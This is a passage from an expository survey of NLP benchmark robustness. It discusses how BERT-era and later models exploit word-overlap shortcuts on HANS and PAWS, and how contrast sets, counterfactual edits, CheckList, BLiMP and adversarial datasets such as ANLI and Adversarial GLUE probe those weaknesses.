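| DA | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

All four models answered "entailment" to nearly everything in HANS. They were almost always right on the half where that was the correct answer and almost always wrong on the other half, so their overall accuracy was between 50 and 55 per cent. Guessing would give a similar overall accuracy, but with about 50 per cent on each half.

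BERT's accuracy varied a good deal between templates. It was 39 per cent on conjunctions, where, for example, "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists". It was 0 per cent on subject-object swaps, where, for example, "The senators mentioned the artist" does not entail "The artist mentioned the senators". BERT recognised about half the time that "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" does not entail that the doctor resigned, but never that it does not entail that the lawyer danced. BERT had therefore learned some exceptions to the overlap rule, though not the ones that a person would find easiest.

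### Whether the data or the design is at fault

A model might fail on subject-object swaps because its design can't represent the difference between subject and object. Or it might represent the difference but not have learned from MNLI how it affects inference. To test these explanations, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new items from the HANS templates to MNLI's 392,702 training items.

BERT and ESIM, retrained on the larger set, scored 100 per cent or just under on all six parts of HANS, so the main obstacle for BERT was the training data. Design matters too. DA ignores word order and, as one would expect, still got only 26 per cent on the lexical overlap items where the rule is wrong. SPINN had done somewhat better than ESIM on misleading constituents after training on the same MNLI items. Retraining raised BERT's accuracy on the MNLI test set only from 84.1 to 84.4 per cent, which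 gives no hint that the original version always gets subject-object swaps wrong and the retrained version gets them right.

Success after this training could simply mean that BERT had memorised the templates, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the training with some templates left out. BERT scored 100 per cent on subject-object swaps without having trained on any. But when every passive sentence in the additional data was labelled "not entailment", BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100 per cent to 0. It had apparently learned another shortcut, predicting the label from the passive form.

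They also tested BERT on comparisons from a different dataset, in which the hypothesis rearranges the words of the premise, as in "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". The extra training raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed items from 28 to 73 per cent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 per cent for long ones. BERT had learned something more general than the templates, but it helped mostly on short sentences like those in HANS.

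### One hundred versions of BERT

If MNLI contains so little evidence against the overlap rule, chance may affect whether a model learns the rule. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting values of the small classifier on top and the order of the training items.

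On the MNLI development set, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On subject-object swaps in HANS, they scored between 0.0 and 66.2 per cent, averaging 19. Accuracy across all the misleading lexical overlap items ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. The models varied less on the misleading subsequence items (1 to 14 per cent) and constituent items (3 to 24 per cent), where they all did badly.

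Such different models can have the same MNLI score partly because very few items contradict the lexical overlap rule. Only 261 of the 392,702 training items do, or 0.07 per cent. If the proportion is the same in the development set, six or seven of its 9,815 items do, and a model that always follows the rule would lose less than a tenth of a point on them. The scores of the 100 models span 1.2 points, or about 118 items, so ordinary variation between runs would hide such a small difference. Partial overlap might influence some other items, but the MNLI score gives little information about what a model will do when the words are the same and their order matters.

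A score of 84 per cent from one training run is not enough to conclude that BERT has learned to recognise entailment. Another run might produce a model with the same score that handles word order very differently, so the score can't distinguish between the two models.

Looking inside the models does reveal a difference. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took these 100 models and mixed the weights of two at a time:

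θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

Here θ_A and θ_B are the weights of the two models, and α runs from 0 to 1. When both models were among the five best on HANS's misleading lexical overlap items, or both among the five worst, the mixtures worked about as well on MNLI as the originals. When one came from each group, MNLI error rose in between, so training had led to two separate regions of good solutions. Juneja and colleagues could also use this method to sort all the models into two clusters with only MNLI items, and a model's cluster predicted its HANS accuracy fairly well.

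Neither cluster had learned the intended skill. Models in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger one took sentence structure into account but were more likely to treat any complete clause of the premise as true. Juneja and colleagues add that the clusters differ in their MNLI scores, so the score is somewhat informative. But all 100 models scored within 1.2 points of one another, so the difference would not be noticeable from a single result.

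In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten models that did best on the lexical overlap items and the ten that did worst. They joined the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another and tested the combination on MNLI. Joins in the first three quarters of the layers had little effect on accuracy. Later joins lowered it considerably, but only when one model came from the best ten and the other from the worst ten. All of the models therefore seem to build up similar information about the sentences but differ in how they use it to choose a label.

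### PAWS, a similar test for models trained on QQP

A model can also use the overlap shortcut on QQP's pairs of questions. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found only about 1,000 pairs in QQP in which both questions use exactly the same words, and 80 per cent of those are duplicates. Training on QQP therefore does little to teach a model that "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" are different.

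Zhang, Baldridge and He built PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling). A program swapped words or phrases of the same kind, such as two place names or two adjectives, in real questions from QQP and sentences from Wikipedia. It kept a new sentence only if a language model scored it nearly as natural as the original. One resulting pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" People then corrected or rejected the new sentences, and five people judged whether each pair meant the same. PAWS includes only pairs on which at least four agreed. For Wikipedia, the researchers also added pairs made by translating sentences into German and back, which usually preserves the meaning.

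BERT scored 90.5 per cent on QQP after fine-tuning on it, but 33.5 per cent on the part of PAWS made from Quora questions. About 31 per cent of those pairs are paraphrases, so answering "paraphrase" every time would score almost as well. When 11,988 PAWS pairs were added to the training data, BERT's PAWS score rose to 85.0 per cent and its QQP score stayed at 90.5. With the same added pairs, a model that represents each question by its words and pairs of neighbouring words improved only from 29.0 to 30.0 per cent on PAWS.

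The results on PAWS resemble those on HANS. BERT can learn to use word order when the training data require it, but a simpler model can't, and BERT's score on the original task is the same whether or not it has learned to. Juneja and colleagues found that the models they fine-tuned on QQP also fell into clusters, and that a model's cluster predicted its accuracy on PAWS.

### Larger models and rare counterexamples

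Later encoders did much better on HANS without any special training. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) compared several sizes of BERT and RoBERTa, with five runs of each. Its table also includes a BERT without pretraining and the earlier results for the smaller BERT.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS (Quora) |
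|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| Smaller BERT, earlier results | 84.0 | 53.8 | 90.5 | 33.5 |
| Smaller BERT | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| Larger BERT | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| Larger RoBERTa | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

The same BERT improved from 53.8 to 62.5 because it was fine-tuned for longer. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, when developers normally stop, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who uses the MNLI score to decide when to stop will therefore stop too early to get the better model.

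The larger RoBERTa's score of 77.1 per cent on HANS is a large improvement, but the test is still far from solved. If the model was right on nearly all of the items where the shortcut works, it was right on only about 54 per cent of the others. No model reached 50 per cent on PAWS, and more pretraining helped little.

Tu and colleagues argue that pretraining helped the better models learn from rare counterexamples in the fine-tuning data, rather than teaching them the correct rule before they saw MNLI. They count 727 MNLI items in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found 261, perhaps because they matched words more strictly, but even the larger count is under 0.2 per cent of the data.

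To test their explanation, they removed the non-entailed items with the highest overlap from MNLI and fine-tuned the models again. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more, and once they had removed 6.4 per cent of the training set, most of the pretrained models were close to guessing. Removing the same number of items at random had no such effect. The experiment supports their view, but 6.4 per cent of MNLI would be about 25,000 items, so most of those removed had only partial overlap, and the models must have learned from these near-counterexamples too.

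Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on QQP together with MNLI, SNLI and HANS, which raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1 to 45.9 per cent. When they removed 228 of the roughly 364,000 QQP pairs, all with the same words but different meanings, accuracy on PAWS fell to 38.2 per cent. When they removed 228 random pairs instead, it was 44.3 per cent. Accuracy on QQP was 91.3 per cent in all three cases. A few hundred training pairs can therefore have a large effect on how a model treats word order without changing its QQP accuracy.

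Scores on HANS improved much more than scores on PAWS because QQP has fewer counterexamples and the PAWS items are harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 items of each kind, all of them soon reached 100 per cent on HANS but struggled to reach 90 per cent on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words and have a complex structure, while HANS sentences average 9.2 words and follow a handful of patterns. Improvement was also uneven within HANS. The smaller RoBERTa reached 88.5 per cent on the lexical overlap part but only 63.9 per cent on the subsequence part. Of the 727 counterexamples, 85 per cent are of the lexical overlap type.

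### Results from 2025 and 2026

The original finding about BERT still holds. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT ten times on MNLI. It averaged 84 per cent on MNLI and 52 on HANS, where it answered "entailment" to 94.7 per cent of the items. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, with instructions but no examples, and it scored 91 per cent on MNLI and 82 on HANS. Its HANS score is well above that of any encoder in the table, though stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o.

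Min, Yang and Wein then added a graph of each sentence's meaning to the instructions. GPT-4o's HANS score rose to 87 per cent, but its MNLI score fell to 75 per cent. They found that the graphs exaggerated small differences between sentences and made the model more likely to answer that one did not entail the other. This helps on HANS, where the usual mistake is to predict entailment when there is none. A better HANS score therefore doesn't always mean better inference, and it needs checking against ordinary items.

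Small models still do poorly on HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 52.3 per cent for the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, given a few examples in its prompt. The researchers had identified attention heads that help the model link a displaced phrase, such as "what" in "what did she read", to its original place in the sentence. Strengthening the output of these heads by half raised the score to 54.9 per cent. The gain is small, but it suggests that the model has some grammatical information that it underuses in this task.

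Large models can still do poorly on these test sets. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned models from two families on only 128 MNLI items, with two labels instead of three. The largest OPT model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 89.0 per cent on MNLI, 59.3 on HANS and 48.6 on PAWS. The largest OLMo2 model, with 32 billion, had similar scores on MNLI (87.4) and HANS (61.5) but scored 18 points higher on PAWS (66.9).

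Boglioni and colleagues also asked whether a model that improves on one challenge set during training tends to improve on others. After allowing for changes in accuracy on the original task, they found no consistent pattern. Accuracy on two sets could rise together for one model and move in opposite directions for another. Passing HANS is therefore evidence that a model does not rely on the shortcuts HANS tests, but it is much weaker evidence that the model avoids others.

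### Unnatural sentences and unfamiliar items

HANS includes sentences that people rarely write, such as "The lawyer by the actor ran". A critic could reasonably say that it tests how models react to strange text, and that failing it is weak evidence of how they read normal text. Its items are also unlike most of MNLI, so a model might fail because it never learned how to handle them.

The strangeness of the sentences alone doesn't explain the pattern of errors. The items labelled "entailment" come from similar templates and use similar words, and the models got nearly all of them right. If odd sentences had merely confused the models, we would expect mistakes on both entailed and non-entailed items. Crowdworkers recruited by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did make mistakes on both, averaging 75 per cent on entailed items and 77 per cent on the rest, while three linguists averaged 97 per cent overall.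 The crowdworkers' scores are lower than the 92 per cent that Nangia and Bowman found on MNLI, even though McCoy and colleagues had excluded everyone who failed a simple attention check. Some HANS sentences are therefore hard for people too, and 100 per cent is not a fair standard for a model, but difficulty can't account for scores near zero on subject-object swaps.

PAWS is less open to this criticism because its pairs start from real questions and sentences, and people checked the resulting pairs. Models trained on QQP failed on PAWS in the same one-sided way.

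The point about unfamiliar items is stronger. Tu and colleagues' results suggest that models fail largely because they have seen too few counterexamples, and BERT did well once it had seen enough. HANS is therefore poor evidence that BERT can't use grammar in inference. But it does give good reason to think that fine-tuning on MNLI often doesn't teach BERT to do so, although a high MNLI score was supposed to show that it had learned. A HANS score also doesn't estimate how often a model will be wrong in use, because half of HANS examples contradict the overlap rules, compared with less than 0.1% of MNLI examples.

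*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looked for the same shortcuts in ordinary MNLI items. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose surface cues and kept those that went with a particular label in the training data. GPT-4o then rewrote items to remove a cue without changing how the two sentences were related, and a second language model checked the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell after the edit, they concluded that it had been using the cue. By this test, BERT relied on nine of ten cues and RoBERTa on six. The cues the method found included shared words and negation. BERT used cues to contradiction that RoBERTa did not, although both had trained on the same data. For film reviews, including SST-2, the method found no cue of this kind that the models relied on.

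## Edited items and items written to defeat a model

Besides building harder test items from templates, researchers can edit ordinary items, which keeps the test close to what people really write, or have people write new items until a model gets one wrong. The table shows what four methods might do with an invented film review, "The film is slow but never dull", whose label would be positive.

| Method | New text | What the model must do |
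|---|---|---|
| Contrast set | An expert writes "The film is slow and never lively" | Label both versions correctly |
| Counterfactual revision | A crowdworker makes the review negative with few changes: "The film is slow and often dull" | Label the revision correctly, sometimes after training on other revised reviews |
| CheckList | A simple new sentence: "The film is not dull" | Not answer "negative" |
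| | A typing error: "The flim is slow but never dull" | Give the same answer as before |
| | An addition: "The film is slow but never dull. I hated it." | Not become more positive |
| Minimal pair | "The film is slow" and "The film are slow" | Give the grammatical sentence a higher probability |

### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that a dataset's builders also edit some of its test items by hand. The edits are small but usually change the correct label. Any cue that the edit leaves in place, such as "never" in the invented review, then appears with both labels and can't reveal the answer. The editors work without seeing a model's answers, so that they don't tailor the items to its weaknesses.

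A contrast set is a group of such edits to one original item. A model's consistency is the percentage of groups in which it labels every item correctly, including the original. If there are two possible labels and a group has one item with each, random guessing gets both right a quarter of the time, and a model that gives both items the same label never does.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. None is a GLUE task, but IMDb resembles SST-2, though its film reviews are longer. In one review the gags are "copious" but the film "fails miserably" to connect with its audience. In the edited version they are "hilarious" and the film "creates a deep connection". BERT labelled 93.8 per cent of the original test reviews correctly and 84.2 per cent of the edited ones. Its consistency, the share of the 488 pairs in which it labelled both reviews correctly, was 77.8 per cent.

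BERT's error rates were 6.2 per cent on original reviews and 15.8 per cent on edited ones, which add up to 22.0. It got at least one review wrong in 22.2 per cent of the pairs, so hardly any pair can contain two errors, provided that the originals in these pairs were about as hard as the rest of the test set. Because the two reviews in a pair have opposite labels, getting exactly one right means giving both the same label. BERT therefore kept the same answer in roughly a fifth of the pairs when the review changed from praise to criticism or the reverse.

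Researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3 per cent on a sample of the original IMDb reviews and 93.9 on the edited ones, so harder texts don't explain the drop in models' scores there. On a reading test called Quoref, however, the researchers' score fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so careful editing can also make items harder for people.

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a good score on contrast sets is weaker evidence than a bad one, because nobody can write every possible edit of an item. But most edits took only one to three minutes, so a thousand would take 17 to 50 hours.

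### Revised items as training data

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowdworkers instead of experts edit the texts, and used the edited texts for training as well as testing. They asked workers to revise IMDb reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The table gives percentage accuracy on original and revised test reviews for BERT and for a linear classifier, which only adds up weights for individual words.

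| Training reviews | Linear: original / revised | BERT: original / revised |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 / 51.0 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 / 91.2 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 / 87.3 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 / 54.3 | 90.2 / 86.1 |

Trained only on original reviews, the linear classifier did no better than guessing on revised ones. Among other things, it had learned to associate "romantic" with praise and "horror" with criticism. Workers had no reason to change a film's genre, so in the combined training data these words appear equally often with each label and no longer help predict it. BERT depended on such words much less, and its score fell by only five points.

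Text that the editors never touched is the better test of the training method. BERT trained on the mixed set scored 85.1 per cent on Amazon reviews, 82.9 on Twitter posts and 89.4 on Yelp reviews, compared with 80.0, 79.3 and 85.3 when trained on the same number of original reviews. The model therefore learned something about sentiment from the revisions that holds outside IMDb.

Kaushik and colleagues did the same for SNLI, the caption dataset whose hypotheses often reveal the label. Workers kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise twice, once for each of the other two labels. They also kept each premise and rewrote the hypothesis. The rewritten premises are a severe test for a classifier that sees only hypotheses, because its answer can't change when the premise does. One such classifier labelled 69 per cent of the original pairs correctly, so it must get both rewritten versions of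 those pairs wrong. For the other 31 per cent, its answer is right for exactly one of the two new premises. Its expected accuracy on the rewritten premises is therefore 31 / 2 = 15.5 per cent, and the measured figure was 15.4.

BERT, trained on all of SNLI, scored 90.4 per cent on the original pairs, 74.3 on pairs with a rewritten hypothesis and 54.3 on pairs with a rewritten premise. It clearly used the premise, since it did far better than 15 per cent, but it made many more mistakes than its score on the original pairs would suggest. Revised training data helped here too. With about 8,300 training pairs, replacing most of the original pairs with revised ones raised accuracy on rewritten premises from 44.6 to 64.6 per cent but lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI items from 77.8 to 73.5.

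Editing broke the link between genre and label, but it also made the wording more predictable, probably because editors have habits of their own, just as the original writers did. A BERT classifier could tell revised reviews from original ones 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When workers made a negative review positive, the words they added most often included "great", "best" and "amazing". The linear classifier scored 91.2 per cent when trained and tested on revised reviews but only 80.0 per cent when trained and tested on original ones, so the sentiment of a revised review must be easier to tell from single words.

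The editors' habits seem less of a problem in SNLI, where BERT's accuracy at telling revised pairs from original ones was at most three points higher than always giving the most common answer. The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp also make it unlikely that the models mainly learned the editors' style. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that requiring minimal changes leads to simplistic edits. They used a language model to write looser revisions with the opposite sentiment, and in some settings training on these worked better than training on the revisions made by hand.

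Small edits can also leave the correct label in doubt. In one SNLI pair, a young man laughs in front of a grill, and the hypothesis "A man is outside" is labelled entailment. A worker replaced the grill with a chair to make the pair neutral. Grills are outdoors more often than chairs are, but people also use grills in kitchens, so one could call both versions neutral. A model that did so would get the original item wrong, even though its answer is defensible. Kaushik and colleagues had three other workers check every pair and discarded about 9 per cent of the data, which removes clear mistakes but not every borderline case.

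### CheckList

Contrast sets and revised reviews measure how often a model goes wrong on items close to real ones, but they don't identify which skill it lacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which uses an idea from software testing to examine one skill at a time, such as negation or the order of events. It has three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known labels. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as a typing error. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

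Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2 and QQP. BERT scored 92.7 per cent on SST-2 and 91.1 per cent on QQP, and RoBERTa scored 94.8 and 91.3 per cent. The table shows the models' failure rates on some of the tests, in per cent.

| Task and type of test | Example | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, functionality | "I despised that aircraft." | 0.0 | 0.2 |
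| SST-2, functionality | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| SST-2, functionality | "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 55.4 | 54.8 |
| SST-2, invariance | Replace one place name with another | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| SST-2, directional | Add "You are lame." | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| QQP, functionality | Eating before 10pm and eating after 10pm | 98.0 | 34.4 |
| QQP, functionality | Someone's life before and after becoming an agent | 100.0 | 0.0 |
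| QQP, invariance | Swap two neighbouring letters | 18.2 | 12.0 |
| QQP, directional | Change a name in only one of the questions | 35.1 | 30.1 |

An average score can hide a specific weakness, as BERT's results on negation show. About 18 per cent of SST-2's development sentences contain some form of negation, and BERT got 91.5 per cent of those right. Yet it failed most of the time when the negation came at the end and reversed an expectation. Film critics may rarely write that way, in which case the weakness would barely affect the SST-2 score.

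On QQP, the two models had nearly the same score but failed in different ways. BERT always labelled a question about life before becoming an agent as a duplicate of one about life after becoming an agent, and RoBERTa never did. RoBERTa almost always labelled "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" as different questions. It always labelled "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" as duplicates, although their meanings differ. It seems to have relied on the order of the names in these active and passive pairs.

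Ribeiro and colleagues chose to report tests with high failure rates, so these rates don't estimate how often the models fail on real questions. Many of the tests also fill a single sentence pattern with different words. A model tends to treat all sentences of one pattern alike, which is probably why so many rates are close to 0 or 100 per cent. The SST-2 models had trained on film reviews but were tested on remarks about airlines. Some tests were plainly unfair. BERT failed 98.4 per cent of items like "This aircraft is not private", where the expected answer was "neutral", a label that SST-2 doesn't have.

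CheckList is more convincing as a way of finding faults than of measuring them. In one experiment, 18 people with experience in language processing each spent two hours testing BERT on QQP. Those who had a list of skills and a tool for making sentences found an average of 6.2 serious faults, compared with 2.2 for those who had neither.

### Testing grammar without training on labels

A CoLA score combines what an encoder learned about grammar in pretraining with what it learned from CoLA's labelled sentences. To separate the two, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. For example, "Many girls insulted themselves" is paired with "Many girls insulted herself". A language model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability,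 so it needs no labelled examples or classifier.

Models give lower probabilities to long sentences and rare words, so probability is a reasonable stand-in for grammaticality only if the sentences being compared are otherwise alike. The sentences in a pair therefore have the same length, with a few exceptions, and differ by at most one vocabulary item or in word order.

OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 chose correctly in 81.5 per cent of the pairs, compared with 88.6 for individual people and 50 for guessing. It scored 99.6 per cent on reflexive pronouns like the one above, but only 71.3 on quantifiers, where people scored 86.6. In one quantifier pair, "No boy knew fewer than six guys" is acceptable and "No boy knew at most six guys" is not.

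*BLiMP* also offers evidence on whether a model could do well on CoLA just by knowing which words tend to be neighbours. A simple model that predicts each word from the four before it scored 61.2 per cent overall and 60.3 per cent on subject-verb agreement, where GPT-2 scored 89.0. Knowing short sequences of words therefore helps a little, but GPT-2 must have learned a good deal more. The comparison does not include BERT or RoBERTa, which did well on CoLA.

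The results don't translate directly into CoLA scores. Choosing the better of two sentences is easier than judging one sentence alone, as the ranking trick on QNLI showed. *BLiMP* also builds its sentences from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises them for having little structural variety and often implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had anticipated the objection about meaning. If "Sam ran around some glaciers" is odd, its ungrammatical partner is equally odd, so oddness can't explain why a model prefers one of them. The lack of variety is still a problem, because a model might apply a rule correctly in the short sentences that a template produces but not in longer ones.

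### Adversarial NLI

People who edit contrast sets avoid looking at a model's answers. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) instead had crowdworkers write items to defeat a model. Each worker saw a premise of several sentences and a target label, wrote a hypothesis to fit the label, and immediately saw the model's answer. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If it was wrong, other workers checked that the label was correct. The test sets contain only items that the model got wrong and whose labels other workers confirmed.

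One premise, for example, describes melee weapons as being for hand-to-hand combat, "by contrast with ranged weapons". The worker's hypothesis, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", contradicts the premise, but the model predicted "entailment".

In the first of three rounds, the model was the larger BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI. For the second, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of RoBERTa on SNLI, MNLI, a fact-checking dataset and the first round's items, and used a randomly chosen copy for each attempt. For the third, they added the second round's items to the training data and took premises from news, fiction, speech and instructions as well as Wikipedia. The rounds produced about 163,000 training items and 3,200 test items. The table gives percentage accuracy, and guessing would be expected to score 33.

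| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| BERT, everything | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
| XLNet, everything | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa, everything | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa, everything, hypothesis only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 60.2 |

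BERT scored zero in the first round because the test set consists of its own mistakes. The last two rows are more informative. In the second and third rounds, RoBERTa did only 2.6 and 1.6 points better with the premise than without it. Nie and colleagues conclude that the items were too hard for the models of the time.

The last row also shows that writing items to defeat a model did not remove cues from the hypotheses. A RoBERTa trained only on SNLI and MNLI hypotheses scored between 29 and 33 per cent on the three rounds, so the cues from those datasets no longer helped. But it scored well above chance after also training on the new hypotheses, so the workers had introduced some new cues, though these were weaker than those in MNLI.

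*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models on the third round's development set, with a few examples in the prompt. The larger models far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT, but none exceeded 70 per cent, including a Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. These were 2024 models without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, so current systems may do better.

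### Adversarial GLUE

Programs can also produce items that defeat a model, and do so much more cheaply than crowdworkers. Unlike the editors of contrast sets, these programs usually look for a change that alters the model's answer but not the correct label. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 methods to five tasks (SST-2, QQP, QNLI, RTE and MNLI). Some methods replaced important words with synonyms or misspelled them, such as by turning "foolish" into "fo01ish". Others rearranged sentences or added distracting text. The test set also includes items that people wrote or designed templates for, some of them from Adversarial NLI and CheckList.

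One QNLI question asks for the population of the Dutch Republic before an emigration. Adding a meaningless web link to the question made BERT and RoBERTa switch from the right answer to the wrong one.

The attacks looked far more successful before filtering. TextFooler, a synonym method, fooled the models on 95 per cent of the SST-2 items that they had previously got right, but only 9 per cent remained after filtering. Wang, Xu and colleagues report that around 90 per cent of the automatically generated items changed the meaning or misled people too, but their breakdown gives a lower figure. Filtering removed 60 to 80 per cent of the items before anyone read them, because they did not fool all the models used in the attack or because too many words had changed. Among the remaining items, 30 to 40 per cent failed because too few of the five annotators agreed, and another 20 to 30 per cent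 because the annotators chose a different label from the original.

Annotators rejected roughly 50 to 70 per cent of the items they saw. The share of invalid items among everything the programs produced could be higher, since heavily altered sentences never reached the annotators. Without filtering, models would be marked wrong for many answers that people would also give.

BERT averaged 85.8 per cent on ordinary GLUE items but 33.7 on the final test set. RoBERTa fell from 91.4 to 50.2. The items had been selected partly by attacking these two models, so low scores were expected. ELECTRA, another encoder, was not used in the selection. It had the highest ordinary score of the six models tested, 93.2, but fell to 41.7. The items therefore exploit weaknesses that these encoders share.

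The human scores of 85 to 92 per cent are less impressive than they look, because Wang, Xu and colleagues kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, then compared one annotator's answer with the majority answer. That filter alone implies a human score of about 80 per cent or more.

More recent models still make mistakes on text altered to mislead them. *aiXamine* (2026), a collection of safety and security tests, averages ten scores for this kind of robustness and reports 77.2 for Google's Gemini 3, 71.6 for GPT-5 and 61.6 for Claude-4.5. Stronger models have since replaced all three. These averages are not comparable with the 2021 results.

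### Whether a model's failures make a fair test

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that a test made of items one model fails on favours models that differ from it, even if they are no better. Suppose models A and B each get 10 per cent of a large pool of items wrong, and their errors are unrelated. If the test contains only the items that A got wrong, A scores 0 per cent and B scores about 90 per cent, although they are equally good.

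The Adversarial NLI results contain a milder case of this. RoBERTa beat XLNet on MNLI and on the first round, whose items targeted BERT, but lost to XLNet on the second and third rounds, whose items targeted RoBERTa. Using several copies of RoBERTa kept workers from exploiting the quirks of one training run, but they could still exploit weaknesses that all the copies shared. Nie and colleagues suggest putting more varied models in the loop, which would spread the disadvantage more evenly.

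Bowman and Dahl also complain that the selection distorts the mix of phenomena. Whatever the target model already handles well disappears from the test, so a later model could lose that skill without any effect on its score. The remaining mix depends on what the writers discover. Among the items that an expert examined, about 38 per cent in the first round and 32 per cent in the second involved numbers or quantities. The share was far lower in the third round, by which time RoBERTa had trained on many such items.

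However, the items test real skills. Adding the Adversarial NLI data to RoBERTa's training raised its accuracy on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62.1 to 80.6 per cent, but made almost no difference on separate tests of negation and word overlap. The largest gain was in a skill the writers had concentrated on, which supports both the value of the items and the complaint about their mix.

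Doubtful labels seem to be a less serious problem for Adversarial NLI than for automatic attacks. An expert considered only 3 to 4 per cent of the items ambiguous or debatable, far too few to explain scores below 50.

As with HANS, a low score is a poor guide to how often a model fails. In the third round, the RoBERTa models under attack scored about 20 per cent on the finished test set. Workers in that round were trying to fool these models, but only 8.6 per cent of the hypotheses they wrote did so and passed a check by other people. That success rate is a better guide to how hard the models were to defeat. Against BERT in the first round, it was 18.3 per cent.

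Bowman and Dahl would keep ordinary test sets for routine measurement and add occasional competitions in which people try to defeat several systems and compare how hard each is to defeat. They also favour contrast sets, because experts can use them to repair gaps in a broad set of ordinary items. But they warn that experts tend to write about the phenomena they already study, so a benchmark made entirely by experts would have a distorted mix of phenomena too.

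## Whether a predictive cue is always a fault

When a word predicts a label, researchers often call the link a spurious correlation, but they disagree about which links the term should cover. This disagreement affects how to interpret a GLUE score. A model that classifies SST-2 sentences correctly by using the word "not" might be relying on a shortcut or on evidence that every reader needs too.

In most sciences, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and light at night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Language researchers use the term more loosely. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, found that some apply it to correlations that exist for no good reason, such as the one between "cat" and the contradiction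 label in SNLI, and others to correlations that do not hold on new data. Still others apply it to every correlation between a single word and a label, including the one between "amazing" and positive sentiment.

### The strict view

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) defend the broadest of these meanings. They call a task a competency problem if no single word carries any information about the label. In a task with two labels, every word would then occur equally often with each. They think a test of language understanding should meet this condition, because the meaning of a text depends on how its words combine.

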